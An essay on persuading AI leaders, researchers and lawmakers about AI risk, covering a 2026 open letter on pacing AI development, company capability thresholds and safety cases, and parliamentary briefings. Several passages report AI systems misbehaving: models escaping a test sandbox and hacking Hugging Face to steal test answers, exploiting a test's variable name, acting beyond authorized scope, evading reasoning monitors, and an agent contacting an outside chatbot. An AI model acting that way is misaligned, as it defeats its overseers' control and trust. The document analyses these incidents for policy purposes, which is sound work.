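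"Our rivals would overtake us" is also a convenient excuse. An advocate can test it by asking whether the leader would accept a rule that every competitor also had to follow, and what proof of compliance would be enough. If the leader would still refuse, the real objection is something else.

The leaders' own statements suggest that they already understand the basic concern. TIME reported that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. Signing it doesn't prove that they have thought through all four steps, but they probably didn't need an introductory talk.

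Amodei also shows that a leader can accept the danger and still reject the remedy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that slowing down made little sense to him in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models then could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them to solve alignment was like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Explaining instrumental convergence again would not have answered this objection. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, on a similar change in the evidence. He said that the risks he had imagined two years earlier were mostly theoretical, but that many alignment problems had since become practical.

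These are all public statements, made with investors, employees and regulators listening. Gates and Field questioned researchers, and Sacher and colleagues surveyed Anthropic's staff in general. In *Why They're Worried*, a student paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) examined why experts had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. None of this work is a systematic study of managers, so the evidence for the three models is much weaker than anything in the 97 interviews. A comparable study would question managers in confidence about their last release, including who had wanted to delay it and what test result would have been bad enough to delay it.

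### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve too fast for people to understand or control. Because they thought no company or country could risk slowing down alone, they asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

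The text does not use the words "AGI", "superintelligence" or "extinction". It refers instead to automated AI research, one of the milestones Toner suggested. It also leaves out unintended goals and resistance to correction, so someone who rejects both technical claims in the risk argument could still sign.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the letter's launch-day list, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total had reached 1,224 a day later and 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. Some of those who had not signed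 may never have received the letter.

Several senior managers signed the letter, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, OpenAI's chief research officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed it as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language.

The signatories held different views. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines wanted the companies to start designing a mechanism voluntarily. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that they had to slow down to survive, while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was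 dangerous yet.

### "Pace" and "pause"

In a letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for an immediate pause of at least six months. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an online explainer, Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to support it. The table compares the letter with the extinction statement from two months later and with *Pacing the Frontier*.

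| | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Loss of control of civilisation, among others | Human extinction | AI progress too fast to understand or control |
| Request | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Treat the risk as a global priority | Develop tools for slowing down if it becomes necessary |
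| Who would have to act | AI companies, or governments if the companies refused | Nobody in particular | The US government, with other countries |
| Immediate cost to a company | A halted training run | None | None |
| Leaders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic | None signed | All three signed | Amodei signed, and OpenAI endorsed it as a company |

Mowshowitz credits much of the letter's success to its wording. He praises the choice of "pace" over "pause", the request for preparation instead of action, and the omission of how bad things could get. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

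But replacing "pause" with "pace" also changed the request. Companies that agreed with the pause letter had to stop a training run, while they could agree with *Pacing the Frontier* and change nothing. The two texts from 2023 help separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the request, because they appeared only two months apart, when the technology and the competition had hardly changed. The three leaders signed the one that mentioned extinction but not the one that would have interrupted their work. This compares only three people and two letters that differed in other ways too, but it suggests that leaders object more to a request that would disrupt their work than to an alarming word.

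Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went through the 2026 letter clause by clause. He was glad it existed but called "pace" a weasel word. He also suspected that "emerging risks" was deliberately ambiguous, so that readers could think of models breaking out of a test environment while signatories could mean machines replacing humanity. He would have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed that this was better but thought the word "stop" would have driven many signatories away. Nobody tested this by offering employees both versions.

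### Amodei's essay and the replies

In September Amodei went much further than the letter and wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He said that two developments had convinced him. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helped to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies during a test. He made three proposals:

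- Each company should give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
- Companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments should try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei had earlier said that it made him "really angry" when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down, because his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He mentions his father's death again at the start of the September essay, before asking the industry to slow down. He apparently came to support a slowdown without anyone having to talk him out of his view of AI's benefits.

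Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* adds that Musk supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow down, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. "Pace" was already being used in different ways. Amodei meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, without halting training. Musk's version might delay only the release of a dangerous model, not its development.

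Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, defended freely downloadable models. Il Foglio's *New fronts and unexpected alliances* (2026) contrasted their position with Altman's and Amodei's support for the July letter. A person could support both causes, but open release makes a slowdown harder to enforce because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

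Huang understands the argument about safety but disagrees about the remedy. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), he said that anyone who wants AI to be safe should develop it in the open, and added, "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe." An advocate could reply that outside evaluators would make development more open. He also sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown, so a better safety argument may not be enough to persuade him.

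Zuckerberg may doubt the forecast. In early July he told employees that the development of AI agents had not accelerated as expected over the previous four months (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If he thinks this is true of the whole industry, a letter about runaway progress will seem premature to him. Measurements of how much AI speeds up Meta's own research would then be more persuasive than a scenario. Meta's chief AI scientist signed the letter, so Zuckerberg could hear the opposing case from someone who works for him.

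### Other reasons for the change

Apart from the wording, the most obvious explanation is the incidents of that summer. In an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that they were trying to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI disclosed the attack a week before the letter appeared. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Amodei warned that a similar but more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and he wanted every company to act as though the attack had happened to it. Anthropic's models had also been involved in less severe incidents.

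The attack seems to have influenced Altman and Amodei, but it can't explain everything. On 4 June, more than a month earlier, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Axios puts "pause" in quotation marks, so Anthropic may not have needed the softer term. Of the 70 comments signatories left on the letter's website, only one mentions Hugging Face, while about 20 mention a race or competitive pressure. Other signatories describe their own work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that the models did more of the work every month.

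OpenAI responded by pausing some training without waiting for anyone else, which also conflicts with the claim that no company can slow down alone. A serious failure at a leader's own company may outweigh their fear of rivals, at least for a while.

Employees probably had some influence too. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for the freedom to criticise their employers over risks, and six of them withheld their names, according to The Hill. Two years later, 867 people gave their names on the first day. AI companies compete hard for researchers, so leaders have reason to care what researchers want. In a later essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down.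 He says that after a few such messages those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits name whatever they think Anthropic would like to hear. Still, an advocate who can't get a meeting with a chief executive might reach them through job candidates.

A chief executive signed the July letter, however, and OpenAI helped to write it, so it was not simply pressure from below. Company leaders may also have had commercial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The leading company gains most from a rule that keeps everyone in their present order. Altman's agreement is slightly harder to explain this way because his company was being overtaken, though a slowdown could also protect both companies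 from smaller rivals.

Finally, the signatories addressed their request to a government. This makes sense because a government can apply the same rule to every company, and competition law may prevent companies from agreeing on a slower pace by themselves. But the approach also let leaders support the letter without promising anything. Donald Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown after Amodei's September essay, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, so leaders who had been waiting for Washington to act could continue to do so.

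Others have since made more specific requests. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from the legislators behind three state AI safety laws that told the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately. By December Amodei had proposed that federal law include a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. An advocate meeting a manager who signed in July could start from either request and ask what the company will do if Congress passes nothing before its next model is ready.

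## Capability thresholds in company safety policies

A manager who accepts that AI could be dangerous still needs to know which test result should delay a launch. AI companies have tried to decide this in advance by writing capability thresholds into their safety policies. A threshold is a defined level of model ability that calls for specified safeguards or decisions. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the easiest to follow in practice, because in 2026 OpenAI applied its top threshold to a real model and published its reasons as it did so.

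The framework opens with OpenAI's mission to make AGI benefit humanity, but OpenAI describes the thresholds without mentioning AGI or extinction. It wants to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

### Ability, test and response

A threshold needs a defined ability, a way to judge whether a model has it, and a response if it does. OpenAI sets two thresholds, "High" for a model that significantly increases an existing danger and "Critical" for one that could create a new kind of danger.

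| Area and level | Ability | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Helps people with only basic training "to create known biological or chemical threats" | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can invent and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
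| AI self-improvement, High | Is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Strong security |
| AI self-improvement, Critical | Can do "fully automated AI R&D" | The same halt |

(A zero-day exploit is a way of using a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.)

These definitions describe things people could observe, as Yudkowsky asked when he proposed tabooing words. They also name particular dangerous abilities, whereas the attempts to measure AGI score a mind as a whole. Some words, such as "many" in describing systems, remain vague.

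OpenAI made the self-improvement threshold more concrete by adding a measure of speed. A model counts as Critical if it lets the company make a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and sustain that pace for several months. A manager could check this on a calendar, but at that pace the company would produce about three new generations in three months, before anyone could say that the speed had lasted. OpenAI therefore added an earlier warning sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but people will find it much easier to disagree about whether a model fits that description.

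### How a score becomes a judgement

OpenAI gives each automated test an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have the ability being tested. It can then order slower studies, such as laboratory experiments or attacks by human experts. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

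Some of these scores can be compared clearly with human scores. For one biology test, scientists wrote down laboratory procedures they had used and introduced mistakes for the model to find. Twelve independent experts with doctorates took the same test. OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

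The tests for Critical biological ability have no such reference point. In one, a model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function. OpenAI chose a threshold of 0.60, on a measure where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. It based this on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that setting the figure "is difficult". Astra scored 0.40. The threshold is closer to an average of informed opinions, though a manager may take it for a safety limit like the rated load of a bridge.

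The tests can also be faulty. In an older test, which OpenAI has retired, a model had to pick proteins that bind to a target without being told how many of the five candidates were right. Some versions of the model inferred that only one was right from a variable name in the test's software that contained "single_true".

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

GPT-6 Astra was the first model for which OpenAI had to use the Critical level. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days.

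"Cannot rule out" is a useful phrase for a manager because it allows precautions before anyone has proved the danger. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model could act through software tools. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cyber risks.

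OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold. Under a rule described in the document, if monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watched. This rule gives a manager a deadline and a budget, which are missing from a warning such as "Humans may lose control."

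OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and designated Astra Critical on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it may have seen some of those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate exercise led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the host computer.

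OpenAI released Astra anyway, because it judged that the safeguards had reduced the risk enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI relied on other filters to catch the rest. On 3 September a limited set of organisations got access, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber abilities at first. The new safeguards could also mistakenly interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

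The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did, but it looks less binding than the table above suggests. OpenAI gave both the attack on Hugging Face and the first results on Astra as reasons for the training pause, so it might have paused less without the attack. A full halt in development apparently never came into force. In August OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, and by September it considered the safeguards good enough. OpenAI also writes the standard for ending a halt, so it can meet that standard by choosing what it requires.

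OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, and two weeks later it designated Astra under the old definitions.

### "Authorized scope"

OpenAI also needed a way to describe a model that misbehaves without any malicious user. *Path to Astra* reported that Astra was far more likely than Sol to "remain within its authorized scope", meaning to do only what its operators had permitted. To test this, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

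Four weeks later the phrase appeared in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), which relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards".

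If the report is right, this release was stopped because of the model's behaviour, which a capability threshold does not measure. An advocate who wants a manager to take unintended goals seriously may therefore be more persuasive asking what the safety policy covers than asking how capable the model is.

The phrase suits managers because they can compare a list of permissions with a record of what the model did, without needing a theory of its goals. But it covers both a model that opens the wrong folder and one that disables its monitor. "Reliably" also has to be defined with a number. If customers give a model a million tasks a day and it stays within its permissions in 99.99% of them, it will exceed them 100 times a day. In September, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

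The largest omission is harm that people have authorised. A company might let a model choose experiments, then write the code, then approve the results. Managers authorise each expansion, so the model never breaks a rule and a log of violations would be empty. But after a few years, nobody may understand the company's research well enough to redirect it, which is close to the last step of the four-step risk argument.

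OpenAI described that outcome more directly when it asked governments for international standards. In a blog post covered in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company warned that people might lose practical control over how AI develops if AI systems took over more of the research, and that AI could then become "on the whole, a danger to people". OpenAI tailors its warnings to the audience, using a term suited to a test report for one and plainer language for another.

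### Safety cases

Under a capability threshold, a test that misses a dangerous ability lets the model through. A safety case instead requires its writers to show that the system is safe enough before they use it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments" that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where accidents can kill people.

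The Preparedness Framework already lists claims that could go into such an argument. OpenAI might claim, for instance, that a model follows instructions even when they are vague, that monitors would catch it if it didn't, or that it has no access to anything it could damage. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a manager can ask what would happen if one were false.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. The monitors read the model's written reasoning, and when testers told Astra to evade them, it sometimes succeeded. A safety case that relied mainly on those monitors would now be weak, and the company would need better evidence that the model behaves well unprompted or would have to restrict the model's access further. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models with no live internet connection.

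On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for safer training and called safety cases "an aspirational north star", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company doubted it could make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings unprecedented complications. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not how staff or customers use a finished model. By November OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

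That is progress for advocates, who have long wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. It would matter more if someone outside the company could reject its argument.

### Dangers without a threshold

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do without advanced AI. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. These are sensible conditions for a policy that managers have to apply, but they exclude some of the risks that worry advocates. A slow weakening of political institutions might fail two of them, since it is hard to measure and isn't immediate. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it thought the problem needed solutions across society, and because persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm.

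The closest match to instrumental convergence is OpenAI's "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" category, which covers a model's ability to "survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources" and commit crimes that add up to severe harm. OpenAI listed it for further research because it thought nobody yet understood the danger well enough to track it. Under that entry, a manager who found this ability in a model would have to move the category to the tracked list, but the entry includes no instructions about stopping the model.

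OpenAI's framework lists the loss of human control among the risks of automated AI research. It also requires safeguards against misbehaviour for any model that is rated High in a tracked area and can act alone for long periods. But these protections depend on the model's category and stage. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI never planned to release the model behind the attack, and the damage happened during a test, while OpenAI was concentrating its monitoring on use by staff and on its largest training runs.

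### When the response changes

OpenAI chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides what to do. Two outside organisations also tested Astra, SecureBio for biological knowledge and Irregular for hacking ability, but they had no vote. A company that rates its own model Critical is at least willing to publish an inconvenient result, although the label may also advertise how powerful the model is.

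Even an exact rule can fail when somebody has to apply it. On 20 September, a month after OpenAI described its 30-minute rule, an agent in training managed to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but according to the Japanese report, the shutdown came two and a half hours after that. Perhaps OpenAI did not class the alert as a breach of a critical boundary, in which case the rule did not apply. The company has since built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this won't help if people take two hours to decide to give the order.

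A company can also change how it plans to respond to a danger without changing how it describes the danger. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that all the policies it compared set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development in such cases, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

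Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would be less able to do safety research. The argument is serious and fits Amodei's later call for companies to slow down together. But the old pledge was valuable because it did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a "significant" lead, at a time when stopping would be expensive.

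OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the rival has done so, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must stay stricter than the rival's. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, but at both companies a manager who knows that a model has crossed a threshold may still need to find out what competitors are doing before she can say what happens next.

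## The case for stating the danger bluntly

A manager can apply a capability threshold for years without hearing that some of her colleagues think AI could kill everyone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that this kind of silence does harm. He used "courage" to mean saying what you believe about the danger. He didn't mean sounding certain or superior, and he accepted that arrogance puts people off.

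### Why softening might backfire

Soares argues that people notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and then treat the belief as shameful too. Hedged language causes a similar problem. A listener who hears only that AI "raises some concerns" will reasonably assume that the speaker isn't very worried, because most people who thought everyone might die would say so.

Listeners also can't respond to a danger that nobody states. Soares recalls a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. At their boldest, they said things like future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official, less timid than the guests had expected, replied that superintelligence might wipe humanity out, and that this could start in as little as three years. Officials' concerns vary, though. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026),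 from Rep. Min's office, describes a congressional roundtable in April 2026 where the discussion turned to existential risk, while some members raised leaks of government data and fake pornography.

Soares draws a similar lesson from SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say plainly that AI could cause extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance described AI regulation as a gift to China or to established companies, and Soares concluded that they had never understood the bill's purpose. He thought the bill looked "fishy" because people who expect AI to kill everyone don't usually respond by asking for annual reports.

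A friend of Soares who helped write the bill drew the opposite conclusion, that a slightly weaker version might have become law. Soares admits that the episode fits both views. The drafters may also have asked for little because they thought they couldn't get more, and a listener can't easily tell that apart from insincerity. Advocates who ask for little in response to an enormous danger should probably explain why.

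His main evidence that advocates underestimate their listeners comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before publication, they asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The sample wasn't random, and even if it had been, five out of seven would be consistent with a true share of strong supporters anywhere from about 29% to 96%. Most elected officials declined to comment, although some praised the book in private. Most people who work in AI also declined, so an advocate can learn very little about researchers and managers from this evidence.

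Soares suspects that advocates mistake their own discomfort at saying something unusual for evidence that others would react badly. Someone who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind told him in an online discussion that they had felt "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, but in hindsight could often find nothing concrete that had been worth fearing.

A reader of the LessWrong copy of *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* pointed out that bluntness also leaves listeners free to disagree. "I think this could kill everyone" doesn't press them to go along with the speaker, as a phrase like "we can all agree" does.

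### ControlAI's briefings

More systematic evidence comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, it informs lawmakers "without mincing words". Its UK campaign began in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes how she wrote to parliamentarians she didn't know, followed up relentlessly and offered them a 45-minute briefing. About 80–85% of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks.

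The adviser starts by showing the lawmaker the 2023 statement on extinction and letting them read the names of the scientists and chief executives who signed it. Then she explains what worries those people. If she opened with "AI poses an extinction risk", the lawmaker would naturally ask "How so?", and she would have to prove the claim on her own authority to someone who doesn't know her. She replaces terms like "AGI" and "frontier systems" with plain descriptions, and uses lines a politician can repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built."

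At the end she asks for a public signature. Parliamentarians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so she pays little attention to compliments and counts what people do. The statement they sign has three parts:

- Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company leaders have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- Specialised AI brings benefits, but superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security".
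- The UK should keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI.

Staff and MPs who saw the statement early on predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". But by mid-May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met had signed. Her *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports more than 100 supporters by February 2026, after 140 introductory briefings. She gave 126 of these to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff.

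The prediction was clearly wrong, but the numbers don't show that the word helped, because nobody offered a similar group of lawmakers a statement without it. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a comparison by lgonza and a co-author, counts 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. If that rate covers roughly 160 people, about 78 of them signed. About 23 of those were among the first 70 people, which leaves about 55 of the next 90, or 61%.

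The two rates may not count people in the same way, but ControlAI's success seems to have grown a great deal while it was asking for much the same thing, so something besides blunt wording must have helped. García Martínez suggests several causes: once the campaign had 40 or 50 supporters, they began to introduce her to colleagues; sexualised deepfakes had made harm from AI a political issue; and people could see the technology improving.

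The comparison also ranks ControlAI among the fastest of nine British campaigns. ControlAI won over parliamentarians at a rate of about 94 a year, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, which promotes a climate bill. But both writers disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and the campaigns asked for different things in different years.

Lawmakers who sign the statement commit to less than the word "extinction" suggests. The statement attributes the fear of extinction to other people, and anyone can accept that those people expressed it. The signatories themselves say only that superintelligence would threaten security and that the government should keep a promise.

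In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, went much further and asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The government declined. ControlAI had been frank with lawmakers about the danger from the first meeting, but it asked for regulation first and argued for a ban as they came to understand the problem.

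ControlAI also drafted the bill that would impose the ban. Although the organisation is known for blunt speech, it changed its vocabulary in the bill. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers AI that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. The definition doesn't mention extinction or compare the system with human intelligence.

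Milder language has persuaded lawmakers too. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which cites estimates that AI could add up to £400 billion to the economy and argues that safeguards would give businesses the confidence to adopt it. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training. ControlAI's first statement asked for less. Soares saw a mild message lead to a mild bill in California, but a mild message can also accompany a strong proposal.

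### Would it work on researchers and managers?

A list of famous signatories impresses an MP partly because she can't check the argument herself, but a machine learning researcher can check much of it and probably knows eminent colleagues who disagree. Soares suggests asking a dismissive listener what they think they know "that the Nobel laureates and the lab heads" don't. A researcher who has spent ten years training neural networks may have an answer, which the advocate will then need to discuss.

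Agreement also has different consequences for the two audiences. A lawmaker who signs asks for rules that other people must follow, while a manager who agrees may have to delay her own product, and a researcher may have to explain a change of subject to a supervisor. The share of MPs who signed is therefore a poor guide to how many managers would act.

Some of García Martínez's lessons also apply to researchers and managers. Advisers who are sure that an audience will reject a word can be mistaken, so it is worth testing the word on more than a few people. After one parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", she began bringing up the next step much earlier. A manager would probably ask the same question sooner.

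Employees who speak bluntly about the industry take a risk that a visiting adviser doesn't. In the online discussion, Soares urged safety researchers at AI companies to mention in interviews, almost as an aside, that the situation is crazy and that stopping would be better. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that large companies let employees talk to the media only if they trust them to be careful. Someone who made such remarks would probably lose that permission, and senior figures might come to see safety staff as "radical troublemakers". The researcher thought an internal memo would do more to change colleagues' minds. Soares agreed that, for people without a public profile, trying frankly to change a company's culture from inside was probably even better than speaking in public.

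The DeepMind researcher also conceded that a listener who takes a careful podcast interview for the researcher's full opinion may draw false conclusions from it. The researcher thought this was a real drawback, but that the benefits outweighed it. That may be right for someone with influence over how a company trains its models, but it is harder to defend for an outside advocate, who gives up candour without gaining that influence.

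### Truth and convincingness

Gates and Burns's reading test prompted a related argument about honesty. One commenter suggested introducing the subject in the least controversial way possible, with ideas that fit a researcher's existing views and gradually imply things she hadn't considered. The commenter compared this to a type of propaganda. Another feared that advocates would choose arguments for their persuasiveness rather than their truth. This critic called the technique "symmetric", meaning it works as well for a false conclusion as for a true one.

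The first commenter removed the mention of propaganda and replied that nobody had proposed saying anything untrue. The commenter would welcome a sceptic using the same technique on them, by starting with points they found sensible and giving them time to think. If everyone did this, the commenter argued, the truest arguments should win. The commenter also thought it more honest to draw attention to a topic than to push someone towards a conclusion, because a person who thinks about the topic may discover that the advocate is wrong. A third participant added that advocates can adapt tone, timing and length without misleading anyone.

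The critic was right that a smooth introduction is no evidence for the conclusion, since a skilled writer could lead a researcher just as gently to the view that AI poses no danger. But a gentle start does little harm if the researcher can examine the conclusion, and the objections to it, before acting on it. The hope that truth will win also depends on her hearing both sides. Many of the researchers Gates interviewed had never heard of alignment, so an advocate may be the only person who raises it with them. In that case the advocate should explain the best objections too.

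### Four acts of tailoring

People use "tailoring" for at least four different acts, and separating them makes the dispute easier to settle. Suppose an advocate wants a researcher to join a project on reward design. The advocate believes that training can give AI systems goals nobody intended, that capable systems with such goals would resist correction, and that there is a one in ten chance of this ending in an existential catastrophe, by which he mainly means human extinction.

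| Act | What he does | When she would later feel misled |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the words | Says "human extinction" instead of "existential catastrophe" | If the new words gave her a different idea of what he fears or how likely he thinks it is |
| Changing the order | Spends 20 minutes on how training goes wrong, then tells her about the one in ten | If she agreed to join before he got to it |
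| Omitting the conclusion | Explains the training problem, stops there and asks her to join | If knowing his reason might have changed her answer |
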